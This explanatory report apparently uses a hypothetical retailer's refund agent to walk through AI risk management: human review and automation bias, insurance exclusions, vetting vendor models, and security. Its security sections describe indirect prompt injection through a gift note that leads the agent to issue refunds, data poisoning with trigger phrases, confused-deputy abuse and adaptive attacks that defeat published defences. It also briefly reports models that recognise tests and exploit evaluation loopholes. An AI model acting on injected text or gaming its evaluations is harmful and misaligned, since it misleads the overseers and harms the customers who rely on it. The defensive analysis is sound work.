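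For the retailer, the better second check is the rule that holds a gift card after an address change. The rule doesn't use the conversation as an input, so a persuasive story can't affect it.

### Human review

Many companies use human oversight as the check that differs most from the AI. Once the postponed duties begin to apply, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret the output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machine output. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must generally confirm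 a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, close to the bottom of the military ranking. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address two causes of the bias: the system's design and the circumstances of its use. The deployer controls many of those circumstances, such as how many cases a reviewer gets in an hour.

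#### Experiments on overreliance

Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong, so the figures don't show how often radiologists are misled in hospitals.

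*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls the uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender". The 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. If the retailer's reviewer did no better, human approval would stop only about a fifth of the agent's bad decisions. Reviewing refunds is different from solving puzzles in an experiment, and an employee who has dealt with fraud for years may do much better, but the retailer shouldn't assume so without checking.

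Overreliance is another kind of dependent failure, because the AI's answer helps cause the human's mistake. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's leading answers made people more accurate when the model was right, but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. The effect did not appear when people worked on parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers. The retailer could therefore show its reviewer the order, the address history and the customer's request, and reveal the agent's decision only after the reviewer has made one.

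Giving reviewers more information about an agent's work doesn't necessarily help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that focusing on an agent's steps gave people useful context but could also justify overreliance. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agents' output, but never generated the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same whether or not they were good at finding a task's defects. So a log showing that the reviewer opened every file is poor evidence that the review worked.

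#### Volume and habit

Reviewers also change with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Some of this shift could be justified, since the agents' code may have improved. Other evidence points more clearly to fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and in 80 of them users had switched on automatic approval when the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

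Sending more cases to a human reviewer can make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose 10 of a retailer's 10,000 monthly refunds are fraudulent. If a reviewer checks only the 500 most suspicious refunds, which include eight of the fraudulent ones, and spots 90% of those, they will stop about seven. If the reviewer has to approve all 10,000 and spots only half of the frauds because of the workload, they will stop five.

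Better conditions help somewhat. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Real reviewers rarely get immediate feedback, since a wrongly approved refund may come to light weeks later or never. The retailer can provide some feedback by mixing staged frauds into the queue and telling the reviewer afterwards which ones they approved. This also measures the reviewer's miss rate, which the retailer needs to know before it counts human approval as a control.

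*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians. Showing an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light beside each AI recommendation raised their diagnostic reasoning scores by 7.6 percentage points. Three other language models produced the ratings. But the researchers had deliberately inserted the errors in the recommendations. Other models may catch an inserted error more easily than one they would have made themselves, so the light could well be green for mistakes that all the models share.

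Human review helps the retailer most when cases are few and the reviewer has the evidence at hand and time to refuse. The gift cards on hold meet these conditions. A supervisor watching thousands of live conversations would be much less likely to stop the agent from disclosing an address, which takes a second.

### Insurance and acceptance

Insurance is a way of transferring risk, one of the options in enterprise risk management. The military ranking of safeguards doesn't include it, because insurance changes who pays for the parcel thefts without preventing any. The lawyers' seven-day deadline also transferred risk, in that case to customers who didn't want it.

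An insurer may demand better controls before it offers cover, which could reduce harm. Liability insurance also provides money to compensate victims even if the company goes bankrupt, though compensation cannot reverse harms such as the disclosure of an address.

Companies may also have less insurance cover than they think. Policies that never mentioned AI used to cover some AI losses by default, but insurers are now adding explicit terms that more often exclude those losses than cover them, according to Fenwick's *End Silent AI Emerging AI Exclusions Coverage Fragmentation and Practical Implications*. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI from a company's general liability policy. Independent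 Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the definition covers any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. That would clearly include the retailer's agent.

A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) has seen insurers increasingly file with US state regulators to use these forms. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* reports that some go further and exclude every loss that involves AI. Courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*, so a policyholder may still recover something. But the retailer would be unwise to rely on a court to restore its cover.

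If the retailer's AI agent discloses a customer's address and her former partner uses it to find and injure her, the claim against the retailer is for bodily injury arising out of generative AI. Because the retailer's insurance policy excludes such claims, the retailer has accepted that risk, even if its risk register still lists it as "transferred".

MIL-STD-882E requires an official with the proper authority to formally accept a known risk before a system exposes anyone to it. For the two highest risk levels, a representative of the system's users must agree first. The retailer's board, by contrast, can accept the risk to its customers without asking them.

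## Assessing models bought from others

The retailer chose the safeguards around its language model but bought the model itself from a provider. It can't inspect the model's code or training data, and the provider may change or withdraw the model after the retailer has approved it. Most companies that use AI are in a similar position. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the people in charge of one part of an AI system often can't fully see or control the other parts.

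### What the frameworks ask

The Federal Reserve's guidance applies the same principles to vendor models as to a bank's own, even though a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, have its own staff or outsiders validate it, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. If the bank customises the model, it should document and justify the changes.

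The guidance excludes generative AI, but a retailer could still use about half of the list. It can compare the agent's refunds with what happened to the customers. Understanding the development data is much harder. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model can ask which loans the vendor used to build it, but a retailer that asks what data its language model was trained on may be told only that it included public web pages and licensed material.

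NIST asks organisations to have policies for risks from third parties, contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems, and regular monitoring of pre-trained models. Its Generative AI Profile, reproduced by myctrl.tools, suggests more specific actions, including checking for over-reliance on third parties, planning for incidents in their systems and testing the fallback. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a digest from a US privacy group, adds that organisations should keep documentation on every third-party component.

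ISO/IEC 42001 has one control on dividing responsibilities between a company and its partners, and another on checking that suppliers' products fit the company's approach to responsible AI. NIST matches both controls to the outcomes on third parties in its own framework. None of these texts specifies how much evidence from a supplier is enough.

The EU AI Act puts a duty on the supplier instead. Since August 2025, the provider of a new general-purpose model has had to give companies that build systems on it enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, including the type and origin of its training data. The provider may protect trade secrets, and some open-source models are exempt. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice fill in a standard form and normally answer further requests within 14 days. A retailer that builds an agent for EU customers could use this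 right, but a company that subscribes to a finished chatbot could not, because the model provider owes the information to the chatbot's maker.

### What providers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data or publishes a log of changes to its model. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A middle group of seven, including Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, averaged 36.

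The summary page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, scored zero for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a buyer can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model having seen the questions before.

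The average was 58 a year earlier, but Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, so the fall may not mean that companies became more secretive. The index also counts only public information, and a large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, so a buyer that needs good documentation can find it, though perhaps not for its preferred model.

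#### Twelve safety frameworks

Providers also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle catastrophic risks such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the 12 that companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It uses 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas, taken from Campos and colleagues' adaptation of practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two more reviewed all the scores.

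| Provider | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
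| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median score was 18%. Much of the shortfall isn't due to missing knowledge, because a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every provider scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and seven scored zero on involving internal audit. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard for a customer to tell whether the company has broken a promise.

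Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and they scored companies on what they wrote rather than what they did. A company may do more or less than it wrote. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Rankings also depend on the method. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave the two almost equal scores. Three of the researchers had helped to write the benchmark, and their organisation, SaferAI, had contributed to G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the researchers scored.

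The scores have limited use for the retailer, because a provider can plan well for the risk of biological weapons and still sell a model that discloses addresses. They are more useful to a buyer who wants to know whether a provider makes commitments that outsiders can check.

### Parts that engineers can't inspect

Safety engineers have long bought components whose development they couldn't see. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, calls such a component "software of unknown provenance". The term covers software not developed for medical devices, and older software without adequate development records. Manufacturers may still use such software, but where a failure could cause injury, they have to specify what they need it to do, record the exact version, check the supplier's published list of faults for any that could contribute to harm, and assess each update.

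IEC 62304 also requires manufacturers to classify all their software by how much harm it could do. They must assume that the software will fail, then ask whether anything outside it keeps the risk acceptable. The retailer could likewise assume that its model will sometimes try to disclose an address, and rely on the account system's code check to prevent this. The less a provider discloses about its model, the more the retailer should rely on such external checks.

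Car part suppliers often develop parts before they know which car will use them. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier of a braking chip might assume, for instance, that the car's own software will notice a fault within 10 milliseconds. The supplier records this assumption, and the carmaker has to check that it holds. If it doesn't, one of them must change the design. When a carmaker and a supplier develop a part together, the standard requires them to agree on who does which safety work and what evidence they exchange.

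A general-purpose language model is also developed out of context, but its provider rarely lists assumptions that a customer could check this precisely. A carmaker that orders two million chips can also insist on an agreement, while a retailer usually has to accept the model provider's standard terms.

Suppliers of certified industrial components provide a safety manual, which sets out how the component can fail and the conditions under which its claimed failure rates hold. The closest equivalent for AI is the model card, which describes a model's intended uses and test results but seldom gives a failure rate that a customer could apply to its own use. The tests behind model cards have also become less dependable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

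### Operating history and new versions

A supplier can sometimes offer a "proven in use" argument instead, claiming that a component has run long enough, with few enough failures, to justify relying on it. For its most demanding functions, ISO 26262 sets a limit of one incident per billion hours at 70% confidence. Showing this takes about 1.2 billion hours of operation without an incident, which a million cars driven 300 hours a year would reach in four years. But the component must stay essentially the same, its new use must resemble the old one, and someone must have recorded the failures.

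Software that has worked well in one use can fail in another. The European rocket Ariane 5 carried guidance software that had worked well for years on Ariane 4, which flew a different trajectory. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, a number became too large for the space the program allowed it, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996.

With language models, both the component and its use keep changing. A provider may truthfully say that its model has handled billions of conversations, but most of those involved different instructions and tools from the buyer's. The provider also wouldn't have heard about errors such as a gift card sent to the wrong house.

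The retailer's own history is more relevant, but it applies only to the model version that produced it. Suppose the agent handles 1.2 million conversations in six months and never discloses an address to the wrong person. If the retailer would have noticed every disclosure, the 3/n rule puts the disclosure rate below about 2.5 in a million. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 15 months of traffic, all from the same version. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites reports that providers now keep models available for 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24, so the provider may withdraw the model before the retailer has collected enough evidence.

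#### How much behaviour changes

New versions of a model are usually better on average but can be worse on particular questions, so evidence from an old version may no longer hold. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to each of three successive OpenAI models 50 times. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but the newer model was reliably worse on 8.3% of the instruction-following questions and better on 11.3%.

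The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the same score by 3.9 points, but almost all of the drop disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored small departures from the required format. A human reader might not notice these departures, but they matter to the retailer because its refund system accepts only exactly formatted commands. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests that the models sometimes failed, so responses to routine requests probably change less.

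The buyer's own instructions also affect the result. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers models that judge whether a document answers a search query. After an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the new model got 4.8% of cases wrong that the old one had got right. With more detailed instructions, the figure was 11.5%. A provider can't measure this for its customers, because it doesn't know what instructions they use.

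#### Unannounced changes

A model can also change while its name stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely next words or fragments. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so they looked for lasting shifts. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or about one per service every 14 months, and none at OpenAI.

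Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download. A company that hosts one of these models can still alter the software or hardware it runs on, though buyers may expect such models to be the most stable. Two hosting companies declined to give details when Chauvin and colleagues asked about suspected changes, and one said it made changes regularly. The method can't show whether a change matters to customers, but it costs about 14 cents a year per service, so a retailer could use it to decide when to repeat more expensive tests. Only about a quarter of the services on one large marketplace provide the probabilities the method requires.

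*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code from Anthropic's Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that an unannounced change to the model was the cause. This is weak evidence, because an unchanged model may write different code on different days.

### An assessment of the retailer's model

The retailer can do a reasonable assessment without seeing inside the model. It starts by asking the provider for:

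- the model card and test results for the exact version it will use;
- known faults, and a log of changes from the previous version;
- the policy on updates and retirement;
- what the provider keeps from customers' conversations, and who can read it;
- the name of any other company that hosts the model.

A missing answer should go into the risk register as "unknown", with a safeguard that would work even if the true answer were bad. For instance, if the provider won't discuss its faults, the retailer shouldn't let the model decide who the customer is.

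Next, the retailer tests the model on its own cases. It might collect 400 of them, including ordinary refunds, expired cards, impostors with packing slips and customers who have fled a violent partner. Staff should base them on real conversations with the names removed, partly so that the model can't easily recognise a test. The retailer should run the cases through the whole agent, with its instructions and copies of its tools, because the model alone can't issue a refund.

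The retailer should run each case several times. If the agent gives in to a certain cover story 5% of the time, a single run will miss this 19 times out of 20, while 50 runs have a 92% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The retailer should also compare versions case by case. If the old version handles 376 of the 400 cases correctly and the new one 384, the new one may have fixed 20 cases and broken 12. If the fixes are politer refund messages and the 12 broken cases involve impostors, the retailer should refuse the upgrade.

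#### Contract terms

The contract should let the retailer choose a fixed version and require notice before that version changes or ends. MLflow's *Managing AI Vendor Risk for Enterprise AI Teams* recommends defining a "material" change in behaviour objectively. This is sensible but not enough, because a provider can't know whether an update affects refunds. The clause should also cover changes the provider does know about, such as new parameters, a compressed version of the model or a new hosting company.

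How much notice the retailer needs depends on how long its own work takes. If it needs two weeks to run the tests, four weeks to try the new version on a few real customers and two weeks to fix problems, it needs 56 days' notice. According to Kim, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, which would leave the retailer four days to spare. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews, so the retailer shouldn't build its agent on a preview.

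Notice of a model's retirement helps only if somebody acts on it. Kim studied public software projects that had moved away from retired models, and estimated that 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI service that had a year's notice. Longer notice probably helps, although moving off that service also required more rewriting, which may have prompted people to plan. Even with six months' notice, 97% of the moves away from another OpenAI model were late. Many public projects have no paying users, so a retailer should do better. It should at least send the provider's notices to the agent's owner, because some developers in the study learned of a retirement only when their software stopped working.

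The contract also needs a deadline for reporting incidents, such as 72 hours after the provider learns of a fault or intrusion that could affect the retailer's customers. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but it doesn't give the providers' customers a similar right to be told.

#### Fallback and exit

If the model fails or gets worse, the retailer can fall back on the ordinary menu described earlier. It could also keep a second model ready, which would need to pass the same 400 cases in advance. The retailer should switch to this model for an hour every few months to confirm that the switch works. Returning to the previous version isn't necessarily safe. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* points out that going back after a successful upgrade can break more cases than the upgrade did.

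A fallback should also make the failure obvious. In one project in Kim's study, an application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" whenever its model was unavailable. A customer-service agent that responded to every error by telling the customer a refund was on its way would do more damage.

The exit plan covers a permanent move to another provider. The retailer should keep its own copies of the test cases, the agent's instructions and the conversation records, and the contract should oblige the old provider to delete customers' data. The work needed to switch depends largely on how the application is designed. Kim found that replacing a model took a median of six added lines of code in applications that only sent it text, 63 in agents and almost 700 where developers had given the model extra training on their own examples. That training doesn't carry over to another model,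 so before starting any, the retailer should account for the cost of repeating it.

The retailer could avoid being forced to retire a model by running an open-weight one on its own computers. It would then control every change to the model, but would need staff to operate and secure the system, and the model might be less capable. This could be a good trade for an agent that mostly looks up orders.

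### Dependence on a few suppliers

Companies that buy the same model can each assess it well and still all be exposed to the same fault. If a cover story deceives one retailer's agent, it will probably work on other retailers' agents that use the same model. Each retailer may have chosen sensibly, since a popular model is likely to have had more testing than an obscure one.

When a provider retires a model, many of its customers can have problems at the same time. In the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, Kim counted 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week beforehand. OpenAI scheduled six older models to shut down on the same day, 23 October 2026. Only 8% of the moves in the study were to a different provider, so retirements do little to spread customers among suppliers.

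A second provider gives less protection against outages if both depend on the same data centres. Suppose each is unavailable 0.5% of the time. If their outages are independent, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of the outages come from a cloud company that hosts both, the beta-factor formula gives more than four and a half hours. During a large outage, the main provider's other customers may also switch to the same alternative at once and overload it.

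The retailer can find some of these links by asking its other software suppliers which models and cloud companies they use, but it can't find out how many of its competitors would need the same fallback. The Federal Reserve's advice to consider shared data and methods has a similar limit, because each bank sees only its own models. Someone who can see across companies has to look for the dependencies they share. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act gives this role to financial supervisors and lets them designate critical technology suppliers to banks and insurers and oversee those suppliers directly, but the act doesn't cover retailers.

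## Securing AI systems

A weakness that many companies share becomes more dangerous when attackers are looking for it. So far the retailer has planned mainly for mistakes and for impostors who lie to its agent. Attackers can also hide instructions in the material the agent reads, tamper with its training data, or steal credentials for the refund system.

Much of securing an AI system is ordinary computer security. For example, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for an April workshop points out that a company can encrypt a model's stored parameters like any other data. But some attacks work only because the target is an AI system.

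### What AI adds to ordinary security

In a prompt injection, an attacker gets a language model to follow instructions that its owner never wrote. The attacker may type them into the chat. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in something the agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a web page. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) studies the indirect version in 14 models.

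At the retailer, someone could place an order with a gift note that contains text addressed to the agent. When the agent later opens that order to answer a routine question, it may treat the note as an instruction and issue a refund. The person in the chat may be the real account holder and know nothing about the note, so checking her identity wouldn't prevent the refund.

Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers largely solved by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no equally firm separation. It receives the retailer's instructions, the customer's message and the gift note as one sequence of text, and its training only makes it likely to follow the right part. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals are developing indirect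 prompt injection tools to use against AI agents.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished model misbehaves, sometimes only when its input contains a particular phrase. The retailer can't check its provider's training data. If it trained the model further on past conversations, it would also give attackers another way to poison it, because anyone can start a conversation. An agent that keeps notes from one conversation to the next has a similar weakness, since one false note can affect many later customers.

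Other attackers want to steal the model or the data around it. The provider has to protect the model's parameters, but the retailer holds the conversation records, the agent's instructions and the credentials for its tools.

An AI agent's permissions also make it a target. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if it can be tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. For example, if a retailer's agent can access customers' accounts, a thief who can't access them directly only has to trick the agent into doing it.

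*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) describes weaknesses in AI as harder to predict, verify and diagnose than those in other computer systems. Some are inherent in the model or its training data, so a company that usually patches security flaws may have no patch to install and may have to limit the damage in other ways.

### What the guidance asks

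NIST is developing several sets of security guidance for AI, and the ones that matter most for agents are unfinished. The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to securing a company's own AI, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The latest full text is the preliminary draft by Megas and colleagues from December 2025, which drew more than 1,400 comments. NIST has since renamed the project, and its *Cyber SI Profile* page lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

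The draft gave each security outcome a priority from 1 to 3. In April, NIST said it would prefer to drop these priorities. It argued that they differ between sectors such as healthcare and retail, that they would soon be out of date, and that a company might struggle to justify spending on an outcome NIST had ranked low. These objections are reasonable, but a small retailer without a security team would probably prefer a rough ranking to an unranked list of about a hundred outcomes.

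The most useful text on agents is a second paper, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a workshop in May. It proposes examples for the next draft, including minimal access, short-lived credentials, extra approval for sensitive actions and a kill switch. These are only topics for discussion so far, and NIST gives no figures on how well any of them work.

The control overlays will be more detailed. SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, has about 1,000 entries (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*). An overlay selects and adapts the entries that matter for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, two of which involve agents, but the only overlay text it offers is an outline for predictive AI, dated January 2026. Slides from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile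 COI Working Sessions* (2026) show that the agent overlay is Volume D of a series planned for 2026 and early 2027. For that overlay, NIST will also draw on the more than 500 responses it received to a request for information on agent security.

On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the new edition focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them, and comments are open until 18 December. The previous edition had the same title (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). SecurityWeek reported that when NIST released the edition before that, in January 2024, it warned that no foolproof protection existed. A shared vocabulary would help the retailer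 compare test reports from two suppliers, but not predict which attacks to expect.

OWASP, the software security group, has finished its list. OWASP (2025) released a top ten for agents in December 2025, to go with its earlier list for language models. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, gives the ten headings:

1. agent goal hijack
2. tool misuse and exploitation
3. identity and privilege abuse
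4. agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
6. memory and context poisoning
7. insecure communication between agents
8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. rogue agents

The headings overlap. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes goal hijack as malicious content changing an agent's objectives or decisions, and tool misuse as including cases where poisoned inputs lead an agent to misuse legitimate tools. The gift note would count as both. The overlap doesn't matter much if the retailer uses the list to prompt ideas, but it would if someone counted the entries to measure progress.

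According to Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, OWASP also proposes "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, limited task. This extends the older security principle of least privilege, which limits access, and the retailer can apply both.

### Securing the retailer's agent

Under the older principle, least privilege, each user or program gets only the access its task requires. Suppose the retailer has two million customer accounts and the agent uses one credential that opens them all. An attacker who hijacks the agent could read any customer's address. If the account system instead issued a new credential for each conversation, and that credential opened only the account of the customer who had passed the identity check, the same attack would expose one account.

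This does little against a violent former partner who passes the check, because that person wants only one account. Least agency helps a bit more. After the customer enters the code from her phone, the website could display her address directly, so the agent never needs to see it.

#### Trusted and untrusted content

NIST suggests treating all external content as untrusted, keeping it separate from the system's instructions, and putting a check before any sensitive action. The retailer could have a model with no access to tools read gift notes and attachments. That model would fill in a short form with an order number and one of six permitted reasons for a refund, and ordinary code would reject anything else. The agent that can issue refunds would receive only the form, so it would never read the attacker's instructions.

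The form can still contain a lie, such as "damaged" for a coat in perfect condition. The separation also can't be complete, because the customer's own messages are untrusted and the agent has to act on some of them. So the refund system still needs its own rules on who can receive money and how much.

#### Approval and limits

The retailer already requires human approval for refunds above $200 and stops all refunds when the day's total reaches $25,000. These limits work better against faults than against thieves, because a faulty agent might issue refunds of any size, while a thief who knows about the $200 limit will ask for $199.

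Ordinary refunds come to about $13,300 a day. A thief with enough accounts could add 58 refunds of $199 each day and stay under the daily cap, which would cost the retailer almost $350,000 a month. Lowering the cap would block more honest customers. A better rule would release the refund for a returned item only after the warehouse has scanned the item. Refunds for parcels that never arrived would need a different check, such as the carrier's delivery record.

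#### Logs and credentials

NIST lists prompts, retrieved content, the agent's use of tools, and approvals as things to log. Retrieved content is easy to forget. If the retailer records only the chat and the refund, an investigator will see a customer asking about an order and the agent sending money for no apparent reason, because the log lacks the gift note that explains the refund. The log should also be stored where the agent can't edit it, or an attacker who controls the agent could delete the evidence.

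Each agent needs its own credential. If it borrows an employee's login, nobody can easily show afterwards whether the employee or the agent ordered a refund. Credentials that expire after 15 minutes are less useful to a thief than ones that last for months, but the retailer must also be able to cancel them at once. The agent handles about 280 conversations an hour, so if finding someone with the authority to cancel its access takes four hours, a hijacked agent will have handled more than 1,100. Before switching the agent back on, the retailer should test that it has fixed the weakness that let the attacker in.

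### Attacks that go around the agent

Attackers may be able to enter a company's systems through third-party software without attacking its AI agents directly. In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems this way in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model parameters, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

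Both companies accept that an intrusion happened, but they disagree about how serious and how proper it was. If Anthropic's account of what the intrusion did not reach is right, separating its business systems from its models limited the damage. The retailer can likewise separate its help-desk and marketing software from the refund system, and it can require suppliers by contract to report intrusions promptly.

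Attackers who use AI also still exploit ordinary security weaknesses. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack in February. The attacker reportedly used stolen credentials to get into devices that had weak passwords and required no second form of identification. A retailer that spends its whole security budget on preventing prompt injection could easily miss these weaknesses.

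### Why past failure rates mislead

A valve that has stuck once in a thousand demands will probably stick about that often next year if its conditions stay the same. An attacker, however, chooses the conditions an AI system faces. Suppose testers try 100 cover stories on the agent and one works. The agent would fail about 1% of the time if customers told these stories at random, but a thief who finds the one that works will use it every time.

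Even a thief who hasn't found a reliable story can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Even without an attacker, one event can disable several safeguards. Ee and colleagues describe a 1961 accident in which a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms, the aircraft's break-up made two others ineffective, and only the last held. An attacker can look for a shared cause of failure like this and design a case that gets past every check.

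The number of attacks also depends on the defence. Suppose each attempt at parcel theft costs a thief $10 in time and fake accounts, and each success yields a $100 parcel. The thief makes money only if more than one attempt in 10 succeeds. Pushing the success rate below that should drive many thieves to another shop, which helps the retailer but not the other shop's customers. A lower success rate won't deter the violent former partner, who isn't after money.

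#### Tests with adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. The tests were adaptive, meaning that the attackers studied each defence and changed their methods to beat it. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

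The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a similar gap in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). The strongest existing attack on an agent worked 11% of the time, but after testers developed new attacks for that agent's model, the strongest worked 81% of the time. In a separate test, repeating an attack 25 times raised its average success rate across five tasks from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost certainly have worked, so some tasks were evidently much harder to hijack than others.

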